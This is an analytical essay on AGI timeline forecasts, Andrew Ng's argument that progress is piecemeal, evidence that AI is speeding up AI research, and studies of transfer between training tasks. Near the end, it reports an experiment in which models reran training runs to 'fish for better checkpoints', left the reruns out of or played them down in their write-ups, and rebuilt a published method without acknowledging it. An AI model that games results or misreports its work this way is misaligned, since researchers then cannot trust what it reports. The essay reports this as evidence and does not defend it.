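Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate all white-collar work. They all now think the first will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026),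 in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of their update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027", which is too short for anyone to score. The Korean blogger Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it comes with no definition. Benaich does grade his own predictions each year, and of the ten from the year before, he marked two as right,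 five as partly right and three as wrong.

### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel's forecast matters because he used to make an argument close to the sceptics'. In July 2025 he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 on the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected AI to equal the best experts in every field soon afterwards.

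Patel does not think today's models are general yet. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less useful at work because they lack basic abilities to learn. He used to expect this weakness to hold AI back for years, but he now thinks AI could take over AI research despite the weakness, and that the research would then remove it.

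AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him that this could happen quickly. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and in the autumn an OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Two years earlier Patel had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models with so much knowledge of so many fields never connected ideas across them to make discoveries, which they now do regularly in mathematics.

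The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel largely accepts this, but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth less to them than a new idea like group theory. An AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model, and it can test a recipe by experiment. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore be much more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

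His example is the transformer, the network design that LLMs use, introduced in 2017. Researchers had already identified attention, its central component, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that knew the whole literature might have done so. But someone working in 2015 would have had many other promising combinations to try, and no way of knowing which would still matter a decade later.

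Patel also argues that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the speedup to the company's use of AI. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. METR's finding is the strongest evidence of the three because it concerns the rate of progress itself. OpenAI's figure measures only spending, and Anthropic itself decided which work counted as led by Claude.

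The harder step is from AI that is good at AI research to AI that is good at everything. A critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without cheating. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as a model's error in predicting text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other domains. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. Training in step-by-step reasoning began with school mathematics and simple programming and is now useful in many other domains.

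One of Patel's replies bears directly on Ng's view. He paid for a study with Princeton student Jerry Han that compared pretraining data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and model-generated text, and Patel points out that machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in law or medicine. If so, AI could automate it along with the rest of AI research. However, the study covered public pretraining datasets, so it doesn't show that anyone can produce good RL environments for hospitals or law firms as cheaply.

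Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. For this to happen, AI systems would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computers and real-world data, with each improvement helping them find the next. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he thinks there is still too little evidence for it. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects the models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear once research speeds up.

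Erdil has the stronger argument that quick success in mathematics may not carry over fully. A proof takes little effort to check once written, but testing an idea for training a large model may require a long and expensive experiment. Still, even his forecast is short by the standards of 2025, when he appeared on an episode of Patel's podcast called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

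As a group, AI researchers have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. 80,000 Hours notes that those surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later the estimate moved to 2025, though models could arguably do it already. Researchers in the 2023 survey, by Grace and colleagues, expected 33 of 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was among the few tasks they expected to take longer, but AI did it within three years.

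In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the record on METR's time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes short of the year-end forecast.

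People who forecast rapid progress have made worse errors about particular dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four predictions that missed. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Amodei thought AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, and Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only correct prediction it lists is the Olympiad gold medal. The site is anonymous and picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about optimists in general. Altman's prediction is also vague enough that another judge might count it as correct.

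One-year forecasts of measurable results have done much better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their accuracy is some evidence that they understood the field, but it doesn't confirm their forecast for 2030, because a person can accurately predict next year's test scores without knowing whether high scores lead to AGI.

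Like the cautious forecasters, the AI Futures Project has been surprised by how fast AI is advancing. Less than three months before its November update, even its most aggressive model implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that AI is speeding up progress by at least that much.

Sceptics' forecasts are harder to check because they seldom include dates. Marcus was wrong to treat everyday questions about carrots and polyester shirts as beyond deep learning's reach, but he didn't say how long it would keep failing at them. Nobody can check Ng's forecast of "decades" for many years unless AGI arrives first. This doesn't make either of them wrong, but it means comparing lists of failed predictions favours whoever made fewer predictions.

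### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The 85% of researchers who did not answer the AI Impacts survey might have given different dates. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but AI Impacts reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as invitees in general. Paying participants probably made the sample more representative by drawing in some people with little interest in the subject. In all three surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected human-level AI significantly earlier than those with one from North America. On Metaculus, the problem is that anyone can join a forecast, and those who choose to forecast AGI are unusually interested in AI.

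The heads of AI companies have an obvious reason to forecast AGI soon, since they need to raise money or, in Huang's case, sell chips. They also see models that nobody outside their companies has tried, and 80,000 Hours judges that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. Others in the debate have smaller interests. Ng's company teaches people to build with AI, a skill that would lose much of its value if AGI arrived in two years. Reputation is at stake for Marcus, who has long argued publicly against the present approach, and for the AI Futures Project, which became famous for a scenario set in 2027.

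A commercial motive doesn't explain everything people in the industry say. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The statement may make their employers' products sound powerful, but it also invites limits on those companies. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that after a decade in AI she was still surprised every few months by how fast it advanced, even though she kept revising her predictions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) writes that some people who expect superintelligence soon have impressive forecasting records and can't be dismissed as charlatans.

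The forecasts of November 2026 are not fully independent, because several draw on METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their new dates. Patel also cites it, and Mowshowitz describes many other people reconsidering their forecasts in response. METR's central estimate was that progress had doubled in speed, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it had studied only one company. If the true figure turns out to be near the bottom of that range, several of these forecasts should move to later dates together.

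## Ng's argument that progress is piecemeal

Ng's fullest account of why AGI is not close is a letter he wrote to readers of The Batch on 17 December 2025, *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He was answering people who expect LLMs to lead to AGI within a few years, and also people who dismiss LLMs as good only for demonstrations. His argument against the first group has four steps:

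1. Pretraining on the public web made LLMs far more general than earlier systems, but developers have now used nearly all the open text there.
2. To make a model much better in a particular domain, developers now have to prepare data or build RL environments for that domain, which takes a lot of labour and many decisions by hand.
3. People have read far less and practised far less, yet they generalise to a much wider range of tasks than the best models do.
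4. So a few more years of the same work won't produce AGI as Ng defines it.

The letter leaves the link between the first three steps and the fourth mostly implicit. Ng was more direct at a developers' conference in New York in late 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’*, he told NBC News that training recipes were so complex, and the work so manual, that there was no way this would reach AGI "just by itself", which leaves room for a breakthrough.

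The third step, that a person gets much further with much less material, matters most. Without it, the second step could describe any learner, since people also study law and medicine separately and from different books. Ng suggests that people may benefit from learning continually from feedback, from better ways of representing what they see, and from mechanisms that nobody yet understands.

The first step needs some qualification. Ng says only that progress became harder, and running out of open web pages did not stop general improvement. Developers can still buy private text or generate new text with a model, and pretraining data kept getting better in Patel and Han's study.

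Ng also concedes to the optimists that LLMs generalise to some degree and sometimes show abilities nobody trained for, which is partly why he expects progress to stay rapid. A much better model next year would therefore not be evidence against his view that progress is piecemeal. It would weaken his argument if models began to learn new domains about as easily as people do, without anyone preparing them for it.

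### Teaching a model a rare programming language

One of Ng's examples is a laboratory that wants its model to write code in a specific programming language. He lists the main tasks in a sentence, but each takes a surprising amount of work. If a few hundred engineering firms use the language to control factory machines, the pretraining data will include some code in it, though perhaps too little for the model to write a program that runs.

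The team starts by gathering manuals, forum threads and public code, and it may also pay firms for private code or hire programmers to write more. Then someone has to clean the collection, because some files won't run, others are for an abandoned version of the language, and some forum answers are wrong. Software can throw out code that fails to compile, but it takes someone who knows the language to notice that a popular tutorial teaches an unsafe way to stop a motor.

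Next, the team removes duplicates. Programmers copy from one another, so one example may appear in 200 projects, and a model that trains on it 200 times tends to memorise it. Exact copies are easy to find. To catch near-copies, engineers can count the short word sequences that two files share. They also need to remove anything that appears in their own tests, because otherwise a high score might mean only that the model had trained on the answers.

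If too little data remains, the team can expand it by paraphrasing. Another model rewrites each explanation in several ways, perhaps as a lesson and then as a question with an answer, so that the training data states the same fact in different words. The team can also generate examples from scratch. It might have a strong model translate Python programs into the rare language, then run both versions on the same inputs and keep the translations whose outputs match.

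The team must then decide how much of this data to add to the training mix, because too little has no effect and too much can make the model worse at other things. After training, the engineers look at what the model still gets wrong. If it keeps misusing timers, someone finds or writes more examples with timers.

Some of this effort helps with the next language. Software that finds duplicates works on any text, but the expert's knowledge of common mistakes applies only to this language. In healthcare and finance, which Ng also mentions, no compiler can reject a bad answer, so experts have to do more of the checking.

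### Teaching a model to use a browser

Ng considers RL environments even more laborious than data. His example is using a web browser, and he notes that a model trained on the entire public web still struggled to use simple websites reliably. One likely reason is that the web has few records of what people click and type as they use its pages.

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to book flights. If the model practised on a real airline's website, it would reserve real seats, and the airline would soon block it. Engineers therefore build an imitation with invented flights, a search page, a payment form and a database. The imitation has to return to the same starting state after every attempt, and many copies have to run at once because RL needs many attempts.

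The engineers then write tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight from Leeds to Dublin that lands before noon on 12 May, and a scoring rule for each one. Good rules are hard to write. A rule that checks for "booking confirmed" on the final page will reward a model even if it booked the wrong flight. A rule that checks the database for the right flight avoids that mistake, but may give full marks to a model that booked the flight three times. Training would then reinforce the triple booking. Someone has to read the high-scoring attempts to find errors the rule missed, then rewrite it.

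As the model improves with practice, the team has to replace errands so that they are neither too easy nor too hard. It also has to vary the website. If the search button is always at the top right, the model may learn to click there, much as DeepMind's Breakout player learned to play with its paddle at one height. The resulting model can book flights on websites somewhat like the laboratory's imitations. How much this training helps it file an insurance claim depends on transfer, which Ng thinks is limited.

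### Résumés, calendars and lunch

Piecemeal work continues after a laboratory releases its model. In a letter in The Batch on 12 November 2025, Ng wrote that he would not trust a leading LLM to prioritise his calendar, screen résumés or choose his lunch by itself, although businesses routinely give these jobs to junior staff. One of his teams built a decent résumé screener, but only after a lot of customisation.

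A new recruiter also needs to hear what the job involves and what the manager cares about. In Ng's account, the recruiter then makes some poor choices, hears why they were poor, and improves. Engineers, by contrast, have few tools for getting an AI system to learn from such feedback, Ng wrote, and those tools are inefficient. His team had to work out what the screener needed to know and put it into the software themselves.

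The example is only an anecdote. Ng gave no error rates and no comparison with junior staff, and the models he had in mind are now more than a year old. The example does show that a model can have broad skills while the work of applying them remains specific to each employer. Ng made the point partly to reassure investors who feared that every improvement in the leading models would put companies building products on them out of business.

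### The hope for one learning algorithm

Ng was sceptical about AGI long before LLMs. He taught students that much of the hype came from confusing narrow AI with AGI. People saw narrow AI, such as web search and smart speakers, improve quickly and concluded that AGI was getting closer. Ng was not sure there had been any progress towards AGI.

Ng's hope for AGI rested on the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. In some animal experiments, researchers disconnected the ear from the part of the brain that processes sound and sent that part signals from the eye instead. The tissue learned to see, as did the part that processes touch in a similar experiment. Blind people have also learned to see, to some extent, with the tongue, using a device that turns a camera's picture into a pattern of small voltages. If one piece of tissue can learn to handle such different signals, perhaps much of intelligence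 comes from a single learning algorithm, or a handful, which engineers might discover and run on a computer. Ng said that nobody knew what the algorithm was.

In another letter, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng wrote that some combination of learning algorithms would produce AGI someday, but that people had probably not invented them yet. He also wondered whether scaling up methods that learn from unlabelled data would help. Pretraining is one such method, and scaling it up helped enormously.

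Today's training recipe falls short of that hope. A brain-like algorithm would learn accounting from a set of accounts and cooking from a few meals, without engineers preparing each subject. LLMs are closer to this than Ng's description suggests, because a single simple rule, predicting the next token, can teach a network almost anything people write about. The laborious part is gathering enough suitable text and then adding practice for whatever text doesn't teach.

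Others have reached a similar diagnosis. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on Patel's podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a model to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, and said he would expect a student who did well after only 100 hours to have the better career. Karpathy has similar complaints about agents, yet he expects AGI much sooner than Ng does.

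### Would enough pieces be enough?

Even if Ng's first three steps are right, AGI could still be close, because piecemeal progress could get there soon if few pieces are left or developers add them quickly. As an invented example, suppose human work consists of 10,000 kinds of task and developers cover 500 in the first year. At that rate they would need 20 years, but if they doubled their rate every year, they would finish during the fifth. Ng gives neither a number of pieces nor a rate, so his argument supports the claim that AGI won't arrive in the next year or two much better than the claim that it is decades away.

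Whether piecemeal progress could lead to AGI also depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work. Millions of people do similar things for a living, such as answering customers, reconciling accounts and writing software, so a company can justify a great deal of preparation for each of these tasks. Developers could plausibly meet the charter's definition one piece at a time. Ng's definition requires a system that can learn unfamiliar tasks for itself, because prepared skills would soon fall short as tax law changes, firms invent procedures, and somebody has to be the first to learn each new program.

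Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Hassabis argued publicly over a similar distinction in December 2025. LeCun said that human intelligence isn't general at all. In his view, it is highly specialised for the physical world and for dealing with other people, and seems general only because we can't conceive of the problems we are unable to grasp. Hassabis called this "plain incorrect". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he replied that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but that a general one could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that a brain's efficiency matters more than what it could do with unlimited pen and paper, and that brains are hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems.

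LeCun's point that people are specialised too weakens any complaint that LLMs are specialised. It has little effect on Ng's argument, because he is comparing how far people and models get beyond what they have practised, on the kinds of task that people do. Hassabis's theoretical standard doesn't help the optimists much either, because a system that could learn anything with enough data might still need a team of engineers to gather it.

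### Could AI do the piecemeal work?

Ng assumes in his letter that people do the laborious part. If AI did it, the work could remain piecemeal and still go quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute calls the growing delegation of such work to AI "AI R&D automation". According to its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, AI agents at the leading companies already write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing.

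AI looks able to do much of the labour in Ng's two cases. Models already paraphrase and translate programs, and building an imitation airline website is an ordinary programming project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a summary of a study by the research group Epoch AI, lists dataset creation among the things AI has already shown it can do. It is harder to say how much this speeds up progress.

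The best evidence comes from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators examined the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their public case relies on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

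METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

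Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace. That reading is much harder to defend when internal models are included. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

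A rough calculation shows how AI could have such an effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) asked what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula implies that their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, because the rest of their work goes no faster.

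Researchers also need computers on which to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

R&D compute here means the computing power used to run experiments. If AI multiplied research labour by 2.8 and nothing else changed, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Doubling R&D compute alone would make it about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.45). Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, and that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but training compute is different from R&D compute.

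This is partly a question of how to assign credit, because by Tadepalli's own account the company buys the extra compute in response to AI's help. It still matters for the future, because if ideas have to wait for experiments, a hundred times as many AI researchers using the same computers would make much less than a hundred times the progress.

Evidence from outside the laboratories was less dramatic in August, when METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration yet in the public record of algorithmic optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient algorithms. METR called this somewhat puzzling, since researchers had reported in January that a simple model could advance the state of the art on five optimisation problems at trivial cost. Laboratories may be keeping their best improvements private, which would explain some of the difference.

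Even if METR's figure for Anthropic is right, it is consistent with Ng's account of how models improve. The index is made of benchmarks with well-specified tasks, for which developers can most easily make data and environments. Scores could rise twice as fast because Anthropic is adding pieces twice as fast. The finding could still undermine his conclusion, because at twice the pace, 30 years of work takes 15. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

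OpenAI's figures show in more detail which tasks AI can take over. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published estimates of how often agents complete a task without human help, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises.

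| Research task given to an agent | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The real improvement would be larger if researchers had begun to delegate harder problems, and smaller if they had learned to delegate only what agents do well. Agents still needed help with more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

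Even so, OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. In a survey about hypothetical trade-offs, the median researcher would rather give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its people, than lose the best coding agents.

Epoch AI tested a more ambitious kind of research. Owen and Bye describe an experiment in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had to invent a new method for the later stages of training. The researchers wanted to know whether the models could match a technique people had recently published, which neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

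Neither model came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that came from breaking the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

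Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several discouraging experiments. So the models had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying it out.

The test was severe in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a method already known to work, and many capable researchers would also fail to invent something equally good with the same resources. But other attempts at whole research projects have had modest results too. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively reports that such projects remain difficult for the best agents. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that does everything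 from choosing an idea to writing the paper. One of the system's manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop, but that workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

These failures concern the kind of breakthrough that might one day make piecemeal work unnecessary. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI can do the piecemeal work itself, which mostly requires applying known methods to one more domain. An agent may be able to build an imitation airline even if it can't invent a new training method.

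The misleading write-ups are a more serious problem for that work, because an RL environment is only as good as its scoring rule. A laboratory that leaves the rules to AI needs a way to tell a sound rule from one that merely produces high scores. An engineer can check a few flight bookings to see whether the right person has the right seat. But a company that uses AI to screen résumés may not know whether it chose well until the new employee has worked there for a year, and it will never find out how the rejected candidates would have done.

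## Whether training on one task improves others

Ng's argument depends on transfer between tasks being weak. If training a model on mathematics also made it better at judging résumés, a laboratory could train only on problems that a program can score.

Transfer is near when the new task shares much of its content or method with the training task, and far when it shares little. If a model trained on algebra got better at geometry, that would be near transfer, while getting better at drafting contracts would be far transfer. There is no agreed scale of distance, so people can reasonably disagree about whether transfer between tasks such as mathematics and programming is near or far.

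To measure transfer, researchers train one copy of a model only on mathematics, then test it and an unchanged copy on other subjects. If the unchanged copy scores 50% on a law test and the trained copy scores 53%, the transfer to law is +3 percentage points. A negative figure means the training damaged an ability the model already had, which researchers call forgetting. Pretraining will have included plenty of legal text, so the experiment can't show how a model would perform on a subject absent from all its training data.

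### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They used RL to train Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, and its scores also rose in coding, science and planning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on problems from the same collection. The table gives scores in per cent before and after RL.

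| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
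| Using software tools (ToolUse) | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Mathematics improved every time, and coding improved clearly in Qwen but hardly at all in Gemma. On other tasks, the same training often improved one model and made the other worse. On tool use, for example, Qwen lost eight points while Gemma gained nine.

The planning scores are hard to trust because, on the same benchmark and before any RL, Qwen scored 10.7% in one study and 54.3% in the other. The two teams must have run or graded the test differently. This discrepancy affects the main result of Huan and colleagues, who measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. Qwen's rise from 10.7% to 65.4% is a relative gain of 511%, more than four-fifths of the total across their four tests of other kinds of reasoning. If Qwen had started at 54.3%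 and reached the same final score, the gain would have been about 20%.

Transfer to law, medicine and finance looks weaker still. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with their versions from before RL. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on coding, but lost 0.3 on tests of legal, financial, medical and similar reasoning. In a controlled experiment, the researchers then trained a very small model on 40,000 mathematics problems. It gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else, but a small Llama model gained 1.4 points outside mathematics in a similar run.

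Results varied widely around these averages. Two of the 18 models were different sizes of the same coding model, trained by the same method. On tasks outside coding, the version with 7 billion weights lost 23 points, while the version with 14 billion gained 24. None of the 18 had more than 32 billion weights, so the study provides little evidence about the much larger models that leading companies sell.

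Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before RL and another 16 after, then sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. About 13% of the new answers used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question, though a rare strategy could easily fail to appear in 16 attempts.

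In their simplified mathematical model, RL on a training problem *x* also changes how often the model chooses a strategy *z* on a new problem *x′*:

new P(*z* on *x′*) ∝ old P(*z* on *x′*) × [new P(*z* on *x*) / old P(*z* on *x*)]^*c*

Here *c* measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose the model originally used algebra and trial and error equally often on both problems, and RL raised its use of algebra to 90% on the training problem. The odds of algebra there went from 1:1 to 9:1. If *c* is 0.5, the odds on the new problem rise to 9^0.5, or 3:1, so the model now chooses algebra 75% of the time. That helps if algebra works on the new problem, but if only trial and error works, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy has dropped from 50% to 25%.

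On this account, RL mostly makes a model more likely to do things it could already do. Some of the evidence fits. On a 2024 mathematics competition, RL raised the share of problems Qwen solved in a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but lowered the share it solved within 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%, a drop of only two problems out of 30. But on a planning puzzle that Qwen had rarely solved before, RL raised its success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

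### Practice and worked answers

Training on worked answers usually transfers less well than RL. Huan and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on a larger model's solutions to the mathematics problems. It did almost as well as the RL copy on MATH500, but its coding score fell from 29.7% to 21.9% and its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that both methods somewhat reduce a model's ability on tasks that need little reasoning, but RL reduces it less.

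A model can even learn the practised task better from worked answers than from RL, yet transfer less to other tasks. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model trained on worked proofs for artificial logic problems scored 97.3% on new problems of the same kind, against 90.3% with RL, but only RL improved its results on other tests. The researchers also tried RL with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. That produced no transfer, so the benefit did not come merely from spending longer on logic.

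The likely reason is that in RL a model learns from answers it wrote itself, so its behavior changes relatively little, whereas it has to change more to imitate worked answers from another source. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, both models were trained on answers written by a larger Qwen model, and Gemma forgot more than Qwen did.

Some of this forgetting is probably an artefact of the tests. After training on worked answers, Qwen scored zero on one science benchmark, but it can hardly have forgotten all its science, because it scored 56% on graduate-level science questions in another. The benchmark on which it scored zero allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, and a model that had learned to reason at length may have run out of tokens or answered in the wrong format.

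The subject of the worked answers matters too. In *X-Reasoner* (2025), training on worked answers from many subjects did slightly better overall than RL on mathematics, and training on the worked answers followed by RL on mathematics did best.

### Practising in one simulated world

Ng is more concerned with RL environments, where a model has to act over many steps. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a small Llama model in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in the others. The four environments were an online shop, household chores, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Training on chores raised success at chores from 26% to 73% but lowered success at shopping from 34% to 15%. Training on shopping lowered success at chores from 26% to 11%.

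The starting model had only just learned to shop, through a short round of RL, and a new skill may be unusually easy to lose. So the researchers repeated the experiment with a model first trained on examples from the shop, the household and the laboratory. This model forgot less, and training on chores lowered its shopping score only from 38% to 31%, but all 12 of its transfer figures were still negative.

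Realistic environments did not transfer better. Training on the puzzle game Sokoban damaged other skills less than training on household chores did. Liu and colleagues suspect that transfer depends on how much a model has to read at each step and how far ahead it has to plan. When they added irrelevant details to the household descriptions, such as the colour of a wall, the shopping score after training on chores was 24% instead of 15%, still well below the original 34%.

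Training on varied tasks appears to improve performance on other tasks more than training on a narrow set. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large Chinese model, found that RL on code and search alone did not improve results on three benchmarks of general tool use, while RL on a wide range of artificially generated tasks improved all three substantially. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) found that much smaller models did not improve significantly when trained on an existing tool-use dataset, but improved after practising varied, invented tasks.

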